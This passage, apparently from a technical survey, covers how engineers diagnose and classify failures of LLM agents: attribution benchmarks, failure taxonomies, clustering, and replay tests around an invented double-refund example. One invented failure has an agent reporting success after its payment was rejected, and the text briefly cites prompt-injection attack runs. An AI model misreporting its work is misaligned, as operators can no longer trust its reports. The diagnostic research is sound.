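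Researchers usually define the target by asking what would have happened otherwise. As Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, put it, a step is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, keeping everything before it and letting the system continue would turn the failure into a success. If *Z* is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the root-cause step is

min{*t* : *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 1}

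or the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the two usual measures. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method names the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve but less useful to an engineer looking for the point where something went wrong.

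Even a perfect method might not find the bug, because Jin and colleagues consider only the model's actions as possible root causes. In the invented double refund, this approach would identify the agent's second payment request as the cause, since checking the first payment would have prevented the failure. It would miss the payment tool's inability to recognise repeated requests, because that defect is not a step in the run. An engineer would still have to work out why the wrong step was possible.

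### Labels made by hand and by injecting errors

Researchers need failed runs with known root causes to measure step accuracy. The first widely used benchmark, Who&When (2025), has 184 failed runs labeled by human experts. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step can require expert knowledge of the task.

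Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how ambiguous agent failures are. They collected 220 natural failures from three agent systems for the TraceElephant benchmark. When experts labelled the failures independently, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. The experts then discussed uncertain cases until they agreed.

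TraceElephant also defines the step at fault differently from Jin and colleagues. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent is responsible for checking it, TraceElephant blames the second agent for missing the mistake, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under Jin and colleagues' definition, the blame may fall on the agent that invented the fact. Careful labellers using different definitions can therefore choose different steps, so scores on different benchmarks are not strictly comparable.

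Injecting errors avoids this disagreement. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes corrupting one action in a successful run and letting the run continue. If the run then fails, the corrupted action is the decisive error by construction. *Who&When Pro* (2026) uses a stricter version, which replays the start of a successful run exactly before injecting an error. It contains 12,326 failed runs with text, images or video.

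The label of an injected error is known for certain, but the error may not resemble those that agents make on their own. A diagnostic method could learn to recognise the injection rather than the error.

### High scores on injected errors, low scores on natural ones

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence of this problem. Its method, which uses no language model, counts words and short letter sequences in each step and learns from labelled failures which ones mark the decisive error. It found the right step in 91% of the 6,257 text runs in Who&When Pro, but in only 27% of the natural failures in TraceElephant.

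The method still found 87% of the injected errors after the researchers hid the task and replaced all numbers and meaningful words with placeholders. The remaining information was mostly punctuation, word lengths and common function words, which provide little evidence of whether a step is correct, so the injected steps probably differ from the others in style or format.

Some injected errors can also be found from their position alone. The injected error is in the last step of 49% of the text runs, so always guessing the last step would be right about half the time. When Duan and colleagues tested their method on agent frameworks not seen in training, it scored 49% overall, no better than that guess.

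Other differences contribute to the gap. TraceElephant's runs average 27 steps, compared with six in Who&When Pro, and TraceElephant has far fewer examples to learn from. The real failures an operator sees are still likely to look more like those in TraceElephant.

The table gives step accuracy on three benchmarks. The figures come from different experiments and in some cases cover only part of a benchmark.

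| Benchmark | Failures | Always guessing the last step | Open models asked directly | Best result | Source of best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | 1% | 15–18% | 53% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro | Injected | 49% | 68–72% | 91% | Duan and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 2% | 23–32% | 38% | Su and colleagues |

The strongest commercial models do much better on Who&When without any special method. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of short runs and 36% of long ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46% and 39%. Judging from the percentages, they used only 63 short and 28 long runs, so each long run counts for 3.6 percentage points. Every commercial model in their table found at least 25% of the errors in long runs, while no small open model found more than 11%. That gap is hard to square with their conclusion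 that larger models are only modestly better on long runs.

Zheng and colleagues also suggest that models contain more information about the error than they give in their answers. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activations of small models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the probe found the right step in 48% of short runs, while prompting the model found it in at most 14%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled failures. Duan and colleagues' word-count method, also trained on labels, reached 37% on Who&When's short runs without access to a model's activations.

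### Rules, dependencies and replay

Models do poorly when asked to read a whole trace of a natural failure and name the wrong step, so researchers have tried to give them better evidence. AgentRx (2026) infers rules from tool schemas, which formally describe what each tool accepts. It checks the agent's actions against these rules and gives any violations to a model, which uses them to choose the decisive step.

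In Deng and colleagues' tests with three open models, AgentRx found the right step in 36% to 40% of Who&When runs, more than twice as many as the same models found from a single reading. It gave no clear improvement on 300 runs from Who&When Pro. Rules of this kind also can't catch an action that is valid on its own but wrong in context. For example, both payment requests in the double refund would satisfy the payment tool's schema.

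Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, tracks how information moves through a run. It first maps which steps use the results of earlier ones, such as a calculation that uses a number from a search. It then flags suspicious steps and traces where each possible error came from and how it affected later steps. Finally, a model compares the candidates and assesses whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. DeFA found the right step in 53% of Who&When runs. When the researchers hid the links between errors and their effects from the final model but changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 40%.

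Long runs remain difficult. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step with the error only 17% of the time, which was still better than the seven methods it was compared with. But across all Who&When runs, it came within three steps of the labelled error 72% of the time, which would save a human reader a lot of work.

Operators can test a diagnosis by replaying the run instead of relying on a model's judgment. DoVer (2026) forms a hypothesis about what went wrong, changes the run at the suspected error and lets it continue. If the run now succeeds, the hypothesis gains support. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested a similar method on TraceElephant. Replays raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% when the system had the correct answer to the task, and from 26.1% to 27.6% when it did not, which is the usual situation for operators.

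Because agents vary from run to run, the operator has to replay the run several times with and without the correction and compare the results. Replays also need a safe copy of the environment, so that the shop, for example, can replay its double refund without sending customers more money.

Better logs helped more than replays did. When Chen, Wang and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from the traces, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. They also estimate that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, because that benchmark records only the agents' outputs. Operators who plan to use automatic diagnosis should therefore also record each agent's inputs.

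AI systems come closer to human judgment on the simpler question of whether a failed programming task was the agent's fault or the result of a defect in the task. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested this with an AI judge that could run code and tests in an isolated environment. The best version, which used GPT-5.2 Codex, reached an agreement score of 0.83 with human labels, compared with 0.93 between the human annotators. Weaker models attributed failures to the task too often, which could lead an operator to overlook real faults in the agent.

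### Agents that remember their failures

Some agents store written lessons from past failures and read them before later tasks. The Reflexion method (2023) carries written feedback from one attempt to the next. Trace2Skill (2026) combines lessons from many traces into a "skill", a set of instructions for a type of task. Separate agents each analyse a trace and propose changes to the skill, and the system merges the changes and removes conflicts.

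The quality of the diagnosis affects how useful these lessons are. Deng and colleagues replaced Trace2Skill's analysis of failed runs with DeFA and left the rest of the method unchanged. They used 100 spreadsheet tasks to improve the skill and another 100 to test it, with two models and two starting skills for each. Accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis, with the largest gain from 63% to 78%. With 100 test tasks, a six-point gain could be luck, but accuracy improved in all four combinations.

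Storing a wrong diagnosis is riskier than putting one in a report, because the agent may follow it in every later run. DeFA named the wrong step in about five out of six of the longest Who&When runs, so an agent that stored a lesson from each of those diagnoses would mostly learn from the wrong part of the run. Some lessons might still help, since advice such as "check every row of the table" can be useful even if it misses the original error. Others would do harm. The instruction to fill empty cells with a best estimate sounded sensible but lowered the spreadsheet agent's score by 22 points. Huo and colleagues also cite an analysis of 10,000 agent runs in which a badly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

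Operators can reduce the risk by treating a new lesson as a hypothesis. They can link it to the incident it came from, test the agent with and without it on tasks that weren't used in the diagnosis, and delete it if it doesn't help. The test tasks have to include cases where the lesson could do harm. For example, if the lesson forbids repeating a payment request after a timeout, some tasks should involve timeouts where the first payment failed.

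## When do two failures belong to the same class?

A lesson or repair from one failure helps with the next only if the same bug caused both. Operators usually have to judge this before anyone has found the bug. They can compare failures by what people noticed, where the run went wrong, how the failure came about, or what would stop it. Each comparison can group the same failures into different classes.

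### Four ways to sort the same failures

Suppose the shop's agent has had five failures. The shop can make its own payment tool recognise an idempotency key, but its supplier's ordering tool does not accept one.

| Failure | What happened | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| A | A payment went through, the confirmation came too late, and the agent paid again | Customer paid twice |
| B | A customer opened two refund cases, and the agent paid both | Customer paid twice |
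| C | An order to the supplier went through, the confirmation came too late, and the agent ordered again | Two kettles arrived |
| D | The agent wrote the amount in words, the payment tool rejected it, and the agent reported success | Customer received nothing |
| E | The harness crashed after a payment and sent the same request again when it restarted | Customer paid twice |

No two of the four methods sort these failures in the same way.

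| Basis for the class | Resulting classes |
|---|---|
| Symptom | A, B and E; C; D |
| Location (the tool in use when the run first went wrong) | A, D and E; B; C |
| Mechanism (for A, C and E, a tool treats a repeated request as new) | A, C and E; B; D |
| Required repair | A and E; B; C; D |

Staff know the symptom straight away, so it is useful for searching a registry. But sorting by symptom puts B with A and E, and a key based on the refund case number would not stop B. How well symptoms predict causes varies a great deal, as *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* found in 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. These were the five strongest links:

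| Symptom | Faults | Most closely linked cause | Share with that cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required software library fails to install | 28 | Libraries changed independently of the agent | 93% |
| The software fails to build | 32 | Libraries changed independently of the agent | 56% |
| The agent behaves oddly | 24 | Faulty handling of the agent's stored state | 50% |
| A request to the model fails | 22 | The model provider's interface changed | 45% |
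| The program stops with an unhandled error | 45 | Components did not pass errors on properly | 42% |

The first link is strong partly because the symptom and the cause describe almost the same thing. An operator who sees odd behaviour and assumes the most common cause would be wrong half the time.

Engineers can read a failure's location from a trace, so they know where to start looking. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures into ten types according to whether they appear in the agent's reasoning, control flow or actions. One type, the "step loop", covers agents that repeat earlier steps without justification. Failure A would probably be a step loop, so an engineer would start with the agent's loop instead of the payment tool.

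Failures in the same place can also need different repairs. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted failures from public software projects by the stage of the work and the ability involved. The largest combination, carrying out actions in the middle of a run, contained 771 failures. The main fault lay outside the agent in 61% of them, for example in a service that was down, and with the agent in 39%. Of 50 failures the researchers inspected more closely, 17 had a visible fix. Developers made the fix outside the agent for all ten external faults, but changed the agent itself for four of the seven agent faults.

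The mechanism is closer to the bug, but people can describe it at different levels of detail. "A tool treats a repeated request as new" covers A, C and E. "The agent retries without checking" leaves out E, because the harness sent the second request in that case. Someone also has to find the mechanism, and automatic methods often identify the wrong step, so many mechanisms in a registry will be guesses.

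Sorting failures by repair gives operators the information they need most, but they learn the repair last, and it can change. If the supplier starts accepting keys, C will need the same repair as A and E. A repair can also be too general to define a class. Switching to a stronger model might prevent A, C and D, but that would not make them one bug.

If two failures must share both a mechanism and a repair to belong to the same class, only A and E belong together. The registry should still link C to them, because an engineer who repairs the payment tool should check whether other tools have the same weakness.

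### Merging and scattering

Matching can wrongly group failures caused by different bugs, or split the failures caused by one bug across many classes. Raymond Chen, a longtime Windows engineer, explains Microsoft's slang for both mistakes in *Microspeak* (2020).

"Bucket bugs" arise when Windows Error Reporting gives many unrelated crashes the same label. In Chen's example, programmers had organised their error handling so badly that the system attributed every unexpected error to one function that only converted errors into a standard code.

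In "bucket spray", a single bug produces many buckets, often with one report each. This happens when the label used to group reports includes details that change every time, such as a timestamp or a random identifier. The system alerts programmers only when a bucket becomes large enough to stand out, so a bug that occurs tens of thousands of times a day can escape notice.

Language models can label the same failure in different words. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which describes software that finds, explains and groups agent failures, gives the example of "inconsistent-timing-artifact" and "invalid-timing-artifact". A registry that matched only identical labels would count them separately.

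Precision and recall measure two different grouping mistakes. Precision is the share of pairs of failures placed in the same class that have the same bug, and merging different bugs into one class lowers it. Recall is the share of pairs with the same bug that are placed in the same class, and scattering one bug across several classes lowers it. Putting every failure in its own class creates no false pairs, but recall is then zero.

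Scattering one bug's failures across several classes is probably harder to notice than mixing several bugs in one class. Fixing one bug in a mixed class tends to reveal the others, as it did with Windows crash reports. But if 50 failures from one bug sit in 50 separate classes, none of those classes reaches the top of the list.

Chen also warns of "failure shift", in which a change to the system gives an existing bug a new label. The old bug seems to have fixed itself and a new one seems to have appeared, so programmers waste time looking for the change that introduced it. An operator who replaces the model that writes failure summaries could cause a similar shift. The operator should re-sort a sample of old failures with the new model before comparing counts across the change.

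### Fixed lists of failure types

Choosing labels from a fixed list keeps them from multiplying. The best-known list for agents is MAST, introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) and based on 150 traces of multi-agent systems. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and errors in checking the work or deciding when to stop.

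Cemri and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 between annotators. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two people sort 100 failures into "model" and "tool", and each chooses "model" 80 times. By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the failures. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

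A kappa of 0.88 means the annotators applied the modes very consistently. But they had compared labels and refined the definitions over several rounds, so people new to the list may agree less. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the failures in a category come from the same bug. For example, two people could agree every time that a task was "incomplete" without learning why.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* draws on software repositories instead of traces. The researchers collected 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted code changes, and sampled 385 of them. Two researchers labelled the faults in batches of 25 and discussed disagreements after each batch. The team ended up with 34 fault types, 12 classes of symptom and 12 of cause, although the abstract gives 13 classes of symptom.

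They then asked 145 developers to rate how relevant each fault type was in practice. The average was 3.97 out of 5, and 122 developers said the list broadly matched their experience. These ratings suggest that developers recognise the types, but they don't show whether two developers would give the same fault the same type. The kappa values in the paper's description of its method measure agreement on choosing and sorting repositories, not on labelling faults.

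The source of the faults also limits what the list covers. Its largest category, with 72 faults, concerns software libraries and installation, which developers deal with before an agent does any work for a customer. One developer in the survey said that many failures are "cases where the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong". Such failures are less likely to lead to a bug report.

Li and colleagues drafted a list of failure types from 397 failures described in research papers, then extended it with 1,196 from public repositories. When a failure didn't fit, they set it aside and added a new type only if several failures shared the same mechanism. The final list has 65 types. They also label each failure with its source, the stage of the work and the ability involved.

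Kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot. The researchers then clarified their rules, and a second person labelled 150 of the repository failures and 80 from papers without seeing the first person's labels. Kappa for the failure type was 0.65 on the repository failures and 0.72 on those from papers. MAST's higher kappa of 0.88 is not directly comparable, because the two lists were tested on different material and MAST's 14 types leave less room for disagreement than the 65 types here.

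Under one labeling rule, annotators label a failure by the stage where the bug entered the run if the evidence shows it, and otherwise by the stage where the failure first became visible. Two failures caused by the same bug can therefore receive different labels if only one has a record showing where the bug entered.

Li and colleagues later applied the finished list to 69 failures from newer papers, and 68 fitted an existing type. The exception was a case of "context collapse". But a list with general types for poorly documented failures will fit almost anything, and one of these types covered 77 of the 1,196 repository failures.

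They also tried to classify their failures using MAST's modes, and judged that 39 of 50 sampled repository failures fit none of them. Many of the 39 involved external services and the software the agent ran in, which a list based on cooperation between agents would probably not cover. MAST makes finer distinctions when the fault lies in that cooperation. An operator with a single agent that calls many tools would probably find more of its failures in the longer list.

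### How ProbeAgent groups failures

Huang and colleagues derived the classes from the failures. They ran 22 combinations of model and harness on tasks adapted from ten benchmarks and collected 1,244 failures. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a summary of each failure and an explanation that included the cause, the trigger and the correct action.

The software converts this text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. Because all the texts describe agents failing, their embeddings make them look more alike than they are, so the software subtracts the average embedding from each. In a test on 12 failures that people had sorted into three classes, subtracting the average increased the gap between the average similarity of same-class pairs and that of different-class pairs from 0.048 to 0.162.

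ProbeAgent then links pairs of failures. GPT-5.6 Sol judges a sample of pairs, and the software uses its answers to set two thresholds. The software links every pair above the upper threshold, where the model judged at least 90% of sampled pairs to share a mechanism, and rejects every pair below the lower one, where the model judged at least 98% to have different mechanisms. Between the thresholds, the model compares each failure with its 15 nearest neighbours, and the software links the pairs that the model judges to share a mechanism.

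Links can form chains. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up connected even if A and C have little in common. ProbeAgent therefore checks each group as a whole. Let *d*ᵢₙ be the average similarity of all pairs inside the group, and *d*ₒᵤₜ the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside it. A group of two or more survives only if

*d*ᵢₙ − *d*ₒᵤₜ ≥ 0.02

If it fails this test, the software removes its weakest links until the group breaks apart, then tests the pieces.

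Suppose the similarity is 0.70 between failures P and Q, 0.65 between Q and R, and 0.15 between P and R. The average is 0.50. If a failure outside the group has a similarity of 0.52 to R, the difference is −0.02 and the group fails the test. The software then cuts the link between Q and R. P and Q now have an average of 0.70, and the most similar outside failure is R, which has a similarity of 0.65 to Q. The difference is 0.05, so P and Q stay together and R is left alone.

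Finally, the model writes a description of each group that must fit every member and exclude the 15 most similar failures outside the group. If the model can't write one, the group stays unresolved, as 29 of 565 did. One successful description covers agents that keep planning a necessary tool call without making it, so the run ends with nothing created. Another covers agents that hand a customer over to a human and then skip the required closing steps.

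### What the groups add, and what they may split

Huang and colleagues compared this method with a fixed list of eight categories on 961 of the failures. The category "incomplete" contained 264 failures, which ProbeAgent spread over 163 groups. Some of the distinctions clearly matter, because an agent that never starts its work needs a different fix from one that finishes a calculation but does not save the file.

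But 163 groups for 264 failures could also be bucket spray. In the full set, 361 of the 565 groups contained a single failure, and the largest contained 15. The group check encourages small groups because it compares an average inside the group with the single closest failure outside, so one near neighbour can be enough to split a group.

Without the check, the number of groups fell from 505 to 23, and one group contained 650 of the 961 failures. Pairs within that group alone make up 46% of all possible pairs, and each would count as the same failure.

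To test the groups, the researchers set aside a quarter of the failures before grouping the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the set-aside failures to groups using only the descriptions, then compared each with one member of its assigned group. It confirmed 91.8% of assignments with the check and 78.0% without it. In a second evaluation the figures were 91.4% and 70.7%, so the benefit does not seem to be due to chance.

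These percentages are much better at revealing merging than scattering. If ProbeAgent had split one bug into five groups, the model could assign a new failure to any of them and still confirm the match. The percentages also exclude failures that the model couldn't match to a description. Because the same model assigned the failures and confirmed the assignments, it may have repeated its own mistakes.

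Two people judged 30 of the failures that the researchers had set aside. They saw each failure with its assigned description and, separately, with a similar description from another group, without knowing which was which. One person accepted 28 of the assigned descriptions and the other accepted 26, an average of 90%. Each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives, or 83%. The alternatives they did not reject may have been too broad, the evidence may have been unclear, or the two groups may have had the same bug. Thirty failures are too few to tell how common each explanation is.

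The required gap between similarity inside a group and similarity outside it is also a choice. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the number of groups from 565 to 659 but only raised the confirmed share from 88.5% to 89.3%, so an operator can't use that share alone to choose the right level of detail. A better test would be whether the software puts all the failures from a bug that engineers have already repaired in one group.

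The groups may also change as the registry grows. The upper threshold for linking fell from 0.630 with 664 failures to 0.568 with 1,244, so two old failures could become linked without any new information about either. Operators using such a method should have someone approve each merge or split.

### Few groups persisted across models and harnesses

A failure that persists when the model changes may be caused by the harness or the task, and one that persists when the harness changes may be caused by the model. Only 27 of the 565 groups contained failures from more than one combination of model and harness, and five of those contained failures from three or more.

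Huang and colleagues examined nine pairs of related agents. Three pairs used the same harness, Terminus 2, with different variants of GPT-5.6. The other six used the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, in different harnesses. Four of the nine pairs shared at least one group, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs.

| What changed | Pairs compared | Groups shared by each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Variant of GPT-5.6 | 3 | 1, 2 and 0 |
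| Harness around Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 |

The paper does not name the groups in this table, but some of its other examples include failures from more than one model. One group, in which agents planned a call but never made it, contained failures from GPT-5.4 nano, GLM-5 and GLM-5.2. This example is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists GLM-5 as sharing no groups with any other agent. In another example, agents based on Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max kept researching until the run ended and never created the required file.

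The overlap between harnesses is weak evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of time in 46% of its runs on Terminus 2, compared with 12% to 13% on the other three harnesses. When the researchers counted only completed runs, one of the two pairs that had shared groups still shared one, and the other shared none. The low overlap also does not prove that most failures are specific to one agent, because ProbeAgent created different tasks for each agent during testing, and small groups are less likely to include failures from two agents.

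### Recurrence in cloud services

Engineers who run cloud services have for years matched new incidents to old ones. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) covers 653 incidents from one year in a Microsoft service that delivers about 150 billion emails a day. Engineers had assigned each incident to a category of root cause.

Among incidents that recurred, 93.8% did so within 20 days. One type, caused by an invalid customer setting, recurred 11 times in 15 days. Some of these repeats probably happened because nobody had yet fixed the cause. Comparing a new failure with recent ones is therefore especially useful, but old classes still matter because the data cover only one year and would miss longer gaps.

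A quarter of the incidents (163 of 653) had a new category of cause, though some may have had precedents before the year began. Software that always chose an existing category would still have misclassified many of them.

The researchers built a system that searches for similar past incidents and gives more weight to recent ones:

similarity = *e*^(−0.3*t*) / (1 + *d*)

Here *d* is the distance between the embeddings of the two incidents and *t* is the time between them. If *t* is in days, an incident from a week ago keeps 12% of its weight and one from 20 days ago keeps 0.25%. This rate of decline suits a busy email service. A shop that sees a double refund once a year would need a much slower decline to find the earlier case.

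The system selects five past incidents from different categories and asks GPT-4 which one has the same root cause as the new incident. When GPT-4 received only the alert, which describes a symptom, the system scored 0.379 on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. When GPT-4 received a summary of diagnostic data such as error logs, the system scored 0.766. In one incident, the alert reported failed connections to a server, while the diagnostic data showed that a single process was using almost all of the machine's open network sockets.

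The score fell to 0.533 when every category counted equally, so the system did worse on rare causes. It also had trouble naming new causes. It labelled one unfamiliar incident "I/O Bottleneck", meaning a problem reading or writing data. Engineers later filed it under "full disk", a label that makes it clear to the next person what to repair.

In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) used 101,308 incidents from a large cloud provider to test how much similar past incidents help GPT-4 propose the cause of a new one. GPT-4's answers scored about 41% higher when the prompt included 20 similar incidents than when it included 20 random ones. Filling the prompt of a larger version of GPT-4 with about 160 incidents lowered the scores by about 10%, apparently because many were irrelevant. The scores measure how closely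 an answer resembles the cause that engineers recorded, so an answer that repeated an engineer's mistake would also score well.

### When to leave a failure unassigned

Software that matches failures to classes needs an option for failures that fit none of them. Chen, Xie and colleagues put "Unseen incident" first in the list of answers that GPT-4 could choose, and ProbeAgent can report that no description fits. People who sort failures by hand need the same option, or they will put unclear cases in whichever class seems closest.

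A workable rule is to assign a failure to a class only when its record supports the trigger and mechanism in the class description, no other class fits equally well, and the repair for that class would have prevented the failure. Otherwise the failure stays unassigned, with any likely classes noted as possibilities.

Suppose the accountant finds another customer the shop paid twice, but the trace is gone and the payment log does not show the refund case numbers. The failure could resemble A, B or E. Filing it with A because A is the most common would make that class look larger and might hide a second customer with duplicate cases. If staff later find two case numbers, they can assign it to B.

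Unassigned failures still count towards the agent's overall failure rate, and staff should regularly compare them with each other and with existing classes. Failures from a scattered bug are likely to be among them. Two failures with the same trigger and mechanism are enough to open a provisional class, and one should be enough if it is serious.

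## When does a repeated failure point to one bug?

An operator with 30 double refunds in one class may still not know whether one bug caused them, because the count rises with the number of runs and can combine unrelated failures. Failures can also cluster in one category because most tasks fall into it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examined 9,199 runs in which an attack on an agent succeeded. In 84.9% of them, the harmful content had reached the agent through a service's response, but 84.6% of the test tasks delivered it that way, so the high share doesn't show that agents are too trusting of such responses. After adjustment, the odds of a successful attack were 1.15 times as high for content in service responses as for content in files and other local data (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), so there may be no difference.

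### Four ways to get 30 double refunds

The software around the model may have a bug that causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur. If the payment tool treats every repeated refund request as new, the shop loses money on each repeat, whichever model sent it. The failure can still look random to staff, who see the double refunds but not the conditions that led to them.

Alternatively, the model may have a tendency that a particular condition brings out. GPT-5.6 Luna often stopped using a valid key when a prompt described a second, invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key". Liu and colleagues repeated the test with three new descriptions that made the invalid key sound useful for recovery and three that were neutral. Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions with the recovery descriptions and in 113 of 120 with the neutral ones. The tool's rules were the same throughout, so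 the difference came from how this model responded to the wording.

The 30 failures may also be part of a base rate that has many small causes and no single defect behind it. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that in 22.5% of the model-task combinations in the Toolathlon benchmark, the model sometimes solved the task and sometimes failed. A failure that happens every time is not necessarily a software defect either, because the task may simply be too hard. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), models behaved consistently on 61 combinations of model and hard task, and were wrong on 52 of them. Hard tasks were defined as those with low average scores, so many wrong answers were to be expected, but the result shows that a model can behave consistently and still be wrong.

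Different bugs may produce the same symptom. For example, a customer may be paid twice because a confirmation arrived late, because there were duplicate refund cases, or because the harness resent a request after a crash.

A model tendency and a tool defect can have the same trigger. Li varied the model, the harness and the tools' rules while keeping the task and the fault the same. When an action had gone through and only its confirmation was lost, six leading models almost never repeated it, but two weaker models did so in 18% of runs. A better model would therefore prevent most of these failures. When the first request was still on its way, even the leading models often repeated the action. Letting every tool accept an idempotency key cut the rate from 61% to 9% in a test with four models. The harness made little difference in either case.

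In cases where checking cannot reveal what happened, Li attributes only 8% of the explained variation to the model. That figure probably understates the model's role in timeouts, because it also covers requests that the network delivered twice, and nearly every model handled those equally badly. With delayed requests alone, GPT-6 Astra duplicated the action in 25% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 72%.

### Comparing runs with and without the trigger

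Suppose that a larger shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds, and staff sort them by whether the payment tool timed out. All figures are invented.

| | Runs | Double refunds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a timeout | 400 | 27 | 6.75% |
| Without a timeout | 9,600 | 3 | 0.03% |
| All runs | 10,000 | 30 | 0.30% |

The rate is about 216 times higher with a timeout:

(27 / 400) / (3 / 9,600) = 216

If timeouts made no difference, only about one of the 30 double refunds would have followed a timeout, so luck is an implausible explanation. The exact ratio is much less certain because it depends on just three failures without a timeout. It would be 324 with two such failures and 162 with four. Staff need to know how common the condition is in all runs as well as in the failed ones, as in Microsoft's search for the faulty Windows driver.

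Of the 400 runs with a timeout, 373 ended without a double refund. That could mean the agent only occasionally handles timeouts badly, or that the staff have defined the trigger too broadly. Suppose the payment log shows that the first payment had gone through in only 30 of the 400 runs, including all 27 that ended in a double refund. The double-refund rate among those 30 runs is 90%, which looks much more like a defect that takes effect almost every time.

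The three double refunds without a timeout need a separate explanation. *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (Liblit, Naik and colleagues, 2005) found that earlier methods, which only looked for conditions associated with failure, performed poorly when a program had several bugs. Its own method separates the effects of each bug. Staff can do something similar by hand if they set aside the 27 failures that the timeout seems to explain and examine the other three. They might find that all three customers had opened two refund cases.

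### What the comparison cannot prove

A hidden cause could produce both the timeouts and the double refunds. For example, an overloaded payment provider might confirm refunds late and process some of them twice. The agent would then have sent only one request for each refund, and a rule against retrying would not prevent the duplicates. Staff can check this by counting the requests in the traces.

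A trigger that someone chose after looking at the failures may also be a coincidence. The three remaining double refunds might all have happened on the same day of the week, which has about a 2% chance of occurring by luck. But if staff checked 50 unrelated features, each with a 2% chance, they would find at least one coincidence about 64% of the time. They should write down the suspected trigger and test it on later runs. The link with timeouts is too strong to explain this way, but a narrower version, such as "timeouts on Fridays with prompt 14", could be a coincidence.

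Even a perfect match between a condition and a failure is weak evidence that the condition caused the failure. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) studied six ordinary applications that failed intermittently and found a total of 292 conditions that were present in every failed run of an application and absent from every successful one. Only 29 of these belonged to the chain of events that led from the bug to the failure.

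One application stored data that expired after a second. Occasionally a temporary fault set off slow error-handling code, and the data expired before the program needed it. 64 conditions matched the failures perfectly, but only 7 were part of the chain of events that caused them. The others were side effects or coincidences.

Fariha and colleagues looked for the real causes by forcing suspected conditions back to their normal values, for instance by delaying one part of the program, and then rerunning the program. If the failure disappeared, at least one of the changed conditions was a cause. The method narrowed down the 64 conditions in 15 rounds, but it assumes a single root cause. It also considers only conditions that occur in every failed run and in no successful one, so it would have ignored the shop's timeouts, which preceded 90% of double refunds and usually did no harm.

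### Changing one thing and replaying the run

A replay restores a failed run to a chosen point, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. According to *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), rerunning the whole task uses a lot of resources, and the results are hard to interpret because later steps may differ for reasons unrelated to the change. Keeping the earlier steps fixed removes some of that variation.

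Even so, as *Repair or Resample?* (2026) warns, a successful rerun may have repaired the failure or merely avoided it through random variation. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by subtracting the results of unchanged replays. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, among other tasks. Another model reads a failed run and replaces one action, after which the agent continues on its own. If *Y* is 1 for a successful replay and 0 for a failed one, the score of a change with *k* replays is

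(1/*k*) Σ *Y*(changed action) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*(original action)

Canale and Soulis ran five replays with the change and five without it. If the agent succeeds in four of the replays with the change and one of those without it, the estimated effect of the change is the difference between the two success rates, or 60 percentage points.

Canale and Soulis called a failure systematic if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the same task. They tested 78 such failures further and dropped 16 because the agent recovered in at least two of five unchanged replays. Two failures in three attempts are therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep failing.

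The shop could take its 27 failed runs, restore each to the moment before the payment tool responds, and replay it five times in a safe copy of its systems. That gives 135 replays for each version of the test. The invented results might be:

| What changes | Double refunds in 135 replays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 121 (90%) |
| The confirmation arrives in time | 0 |
| A different model takes over | 54 (40%) |
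| The payment tool recognises repeated requests | 0 |

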